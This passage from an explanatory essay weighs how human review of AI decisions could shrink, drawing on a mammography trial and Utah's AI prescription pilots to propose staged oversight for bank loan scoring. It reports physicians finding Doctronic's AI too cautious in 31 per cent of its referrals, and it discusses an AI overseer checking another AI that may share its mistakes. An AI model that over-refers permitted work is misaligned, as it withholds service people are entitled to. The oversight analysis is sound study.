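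The trial also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, so the lighter review did not seem to miss more. These results came in 2026, more than two years after the first ones. A bank can never get equivalent data on the people it rejects. Because a radiologist still read every scan, the trial supports replacing the second reader for most women but doesn't show that the first is unnecessary.

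### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah has a contract that provides for less human review. The company Doctronic runs an AI that renews prescriptions a clinician has already written, for about 190 common drugs. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene.

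The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. A second company, Nolla, began a similar pilot in October 2026 with an AI that prescribes acne creams and gels to new patients, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports. The 3 ÷ *n* rule gives the most that each phase could prove if it found no serious errors:

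| Physician review | Doctronic | Highest plausible error rate afterwards | Nolla | Highest plausible error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | 1.2% | First 100 patients | 3% |
| All prescriptions, after they go out | Next 1,000 patients | 0.24% | Next 400 patients | 0.6% |
| Monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | Depends on the number | At least 10% of prescriptions | Depends on the number |

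Doctronic could therefore send out renewals without prior review even if its rate of serious errors were as high as 1 in 80. The 250 patients would be spread across about 190 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug, although some patients renew several drugs. This may be enough for an antihistamine, but the list also includes blood thinners. Nolla's test is even smaller, but its mistakes should matter less because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

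People would still have several roles in Doctronic's last phase. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and refer it to a physician. The system also escalates complicated cases. The agreement also provides for a language model to review every patient interaction, so most renewals would eventually have an AI overseer and no physician. A bank might want a similar arrangement. However, Doctronic would run both the overseer and the system it checks, and the two might make the same mistakes.

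In October, a physician still had to approve every renewal in the pilot, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) promises that the second phase will not start until the first has shown consistent safety. But the agreement only lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, without setting a passing threshold.

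Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives Doctronic's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of them approved. The AI referred the other 28 per cent to physicians, who thought it had been too cautious in 31 per cent of these referrals.

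The 97 per cent figure is biased in the system's favour, because only cases in which the first physician disagreed with the AI got a second opinion. A second physician might have objected to some renewals that the first approved. More seriously, the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might not know about it either, and so might make the same mistake. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to work independently. Utah has started an independent review, which could test this by having other clinicians interview some of the patients from scratch.

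The company can also adjust the system to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. This may well improve the system, but results from before the change would not show how often the new version makes mistakes.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It warned that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated or poor treatment for months or years. Even a renewal that follows the guidelines can be a missed chance to notice another problem. However, Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the fair comparison is with a clinician quickly approving a renewal, not with a full consultation.

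Other states may not follow Utah. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. Evidence that leads one state to end prior review may therefore have no effect in another.

### How little of this concerns fairness

In most of these precedents, the test is whether a machine gets a fact right or avoids an injury. A patient either has retinopathy or doesn't, and a missed cancer is usually discovered eventually. None of the systems chooses between applicants for the same job or decides how much a hospital stay should excuse.

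Fairness still matters in these cases, because a system may be less accurate for some groups, but it was not the main thing anyone had to prove. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, reported no serious safety incidents. The office planned to measure effects on specific groups of patients later. If the pilot followed that order, physicians might already have stepped back from reviewing the AI's decisions before anyone found that it served one group badly.

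Lending is the closest precedent for fairness, but it is a poor one because banks could let scores reject people automatically without first showing that the rejections would be at least as fair as loan officers' decisions. Banks did have to validate their scoring models. Human review can therefore disappear from decisions about people without anyone proving that removing it is safe.

### The order in which review could shrink

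A bank that wanted better evidence could reduce review in stages. Suppose it has 50,000 applicants a year, and each review takes ten minutes:

| Stage | What officers review | Officer hours a year | What the bank should show before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | All 50,000 applications | 8,333 | Officers no longer improve the decisions that the AI would clear, overall or for any group |
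| Deferred cases | 5,000 deferred applications and a sample of 3,000 others | 1,333 | The sample shows few errors, and officers do no better than the AI on deferred cases |
| Samples and appeals | A sample of 3,000 and 1,000 appeals | 667 | – |

In the first stage, the AI overseer would not affect decisions. Officers would record their views before seeing its findings, and an independent team would investigate the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. This stage would cost more than ordinary review because the bank would pay for the officers, the AI and the investigation. But it is the only stage in which the bank can compare the AI with its officers on every kind of case.

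Most of the saving comes from the second stage. The sample has to come from the decisions that the AI clears, because nobody else reads those. It also needs to include more people from small groups than a random sample would. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 60 members of a group that makes up 2 per cent of applicants. Even if officers found no failures among those 60, the group's failure rate could plausibly be as high as 5 per cent. If they instead read all of the group's files, about 1,000 a year, and found no failures, that limit would fall to 0.3 per cent.

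The third stage is much harder to justify, because good results on routine files are weak evidence of how well the AI would handle the deferred cases. The bank would need a separate comparison of officers and the AI on those cases, with both able to call applicants and ask for documents.

Human review could end for approvals before it ends for rejections. In the later phases, for example, Doctronic's AI could renew a prescription alone but would still refer doubtful cases to a physician. People should review rejections for longer because a bank doesn't find out which of its rejections were wrong, and those mistakes harm the applicant more than the bank. It does notice wrongful approvals, and it bears much of the loss from them.

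The bank should also decide in advance what would make it return to the previous stage. Reasons could include a new version of the overseer, too many errors in the sample, or a jump in successful appeals from one group. The bank can go back only if it still has enough trained officers, so it would have to pay some people to stay in practice. Managers who gain from cutting staff shouldn't make these decisions alone. Two newer pilots in Utah need regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight, and a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

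The last stage keeps human review only for appeals, which is roughly what EU and UK law already guarantee when a machine decides alone. Criminal verdicts and other decisions for which a person must answer would not go through these stages, however good the results. An officer would no longer routinely look at the loan application of the woman who was in hospital. She would need to know that a machine had rejected her, have an easy way to ask for a person, and reach an officer with the time to read her letter and the power to approve the loan.
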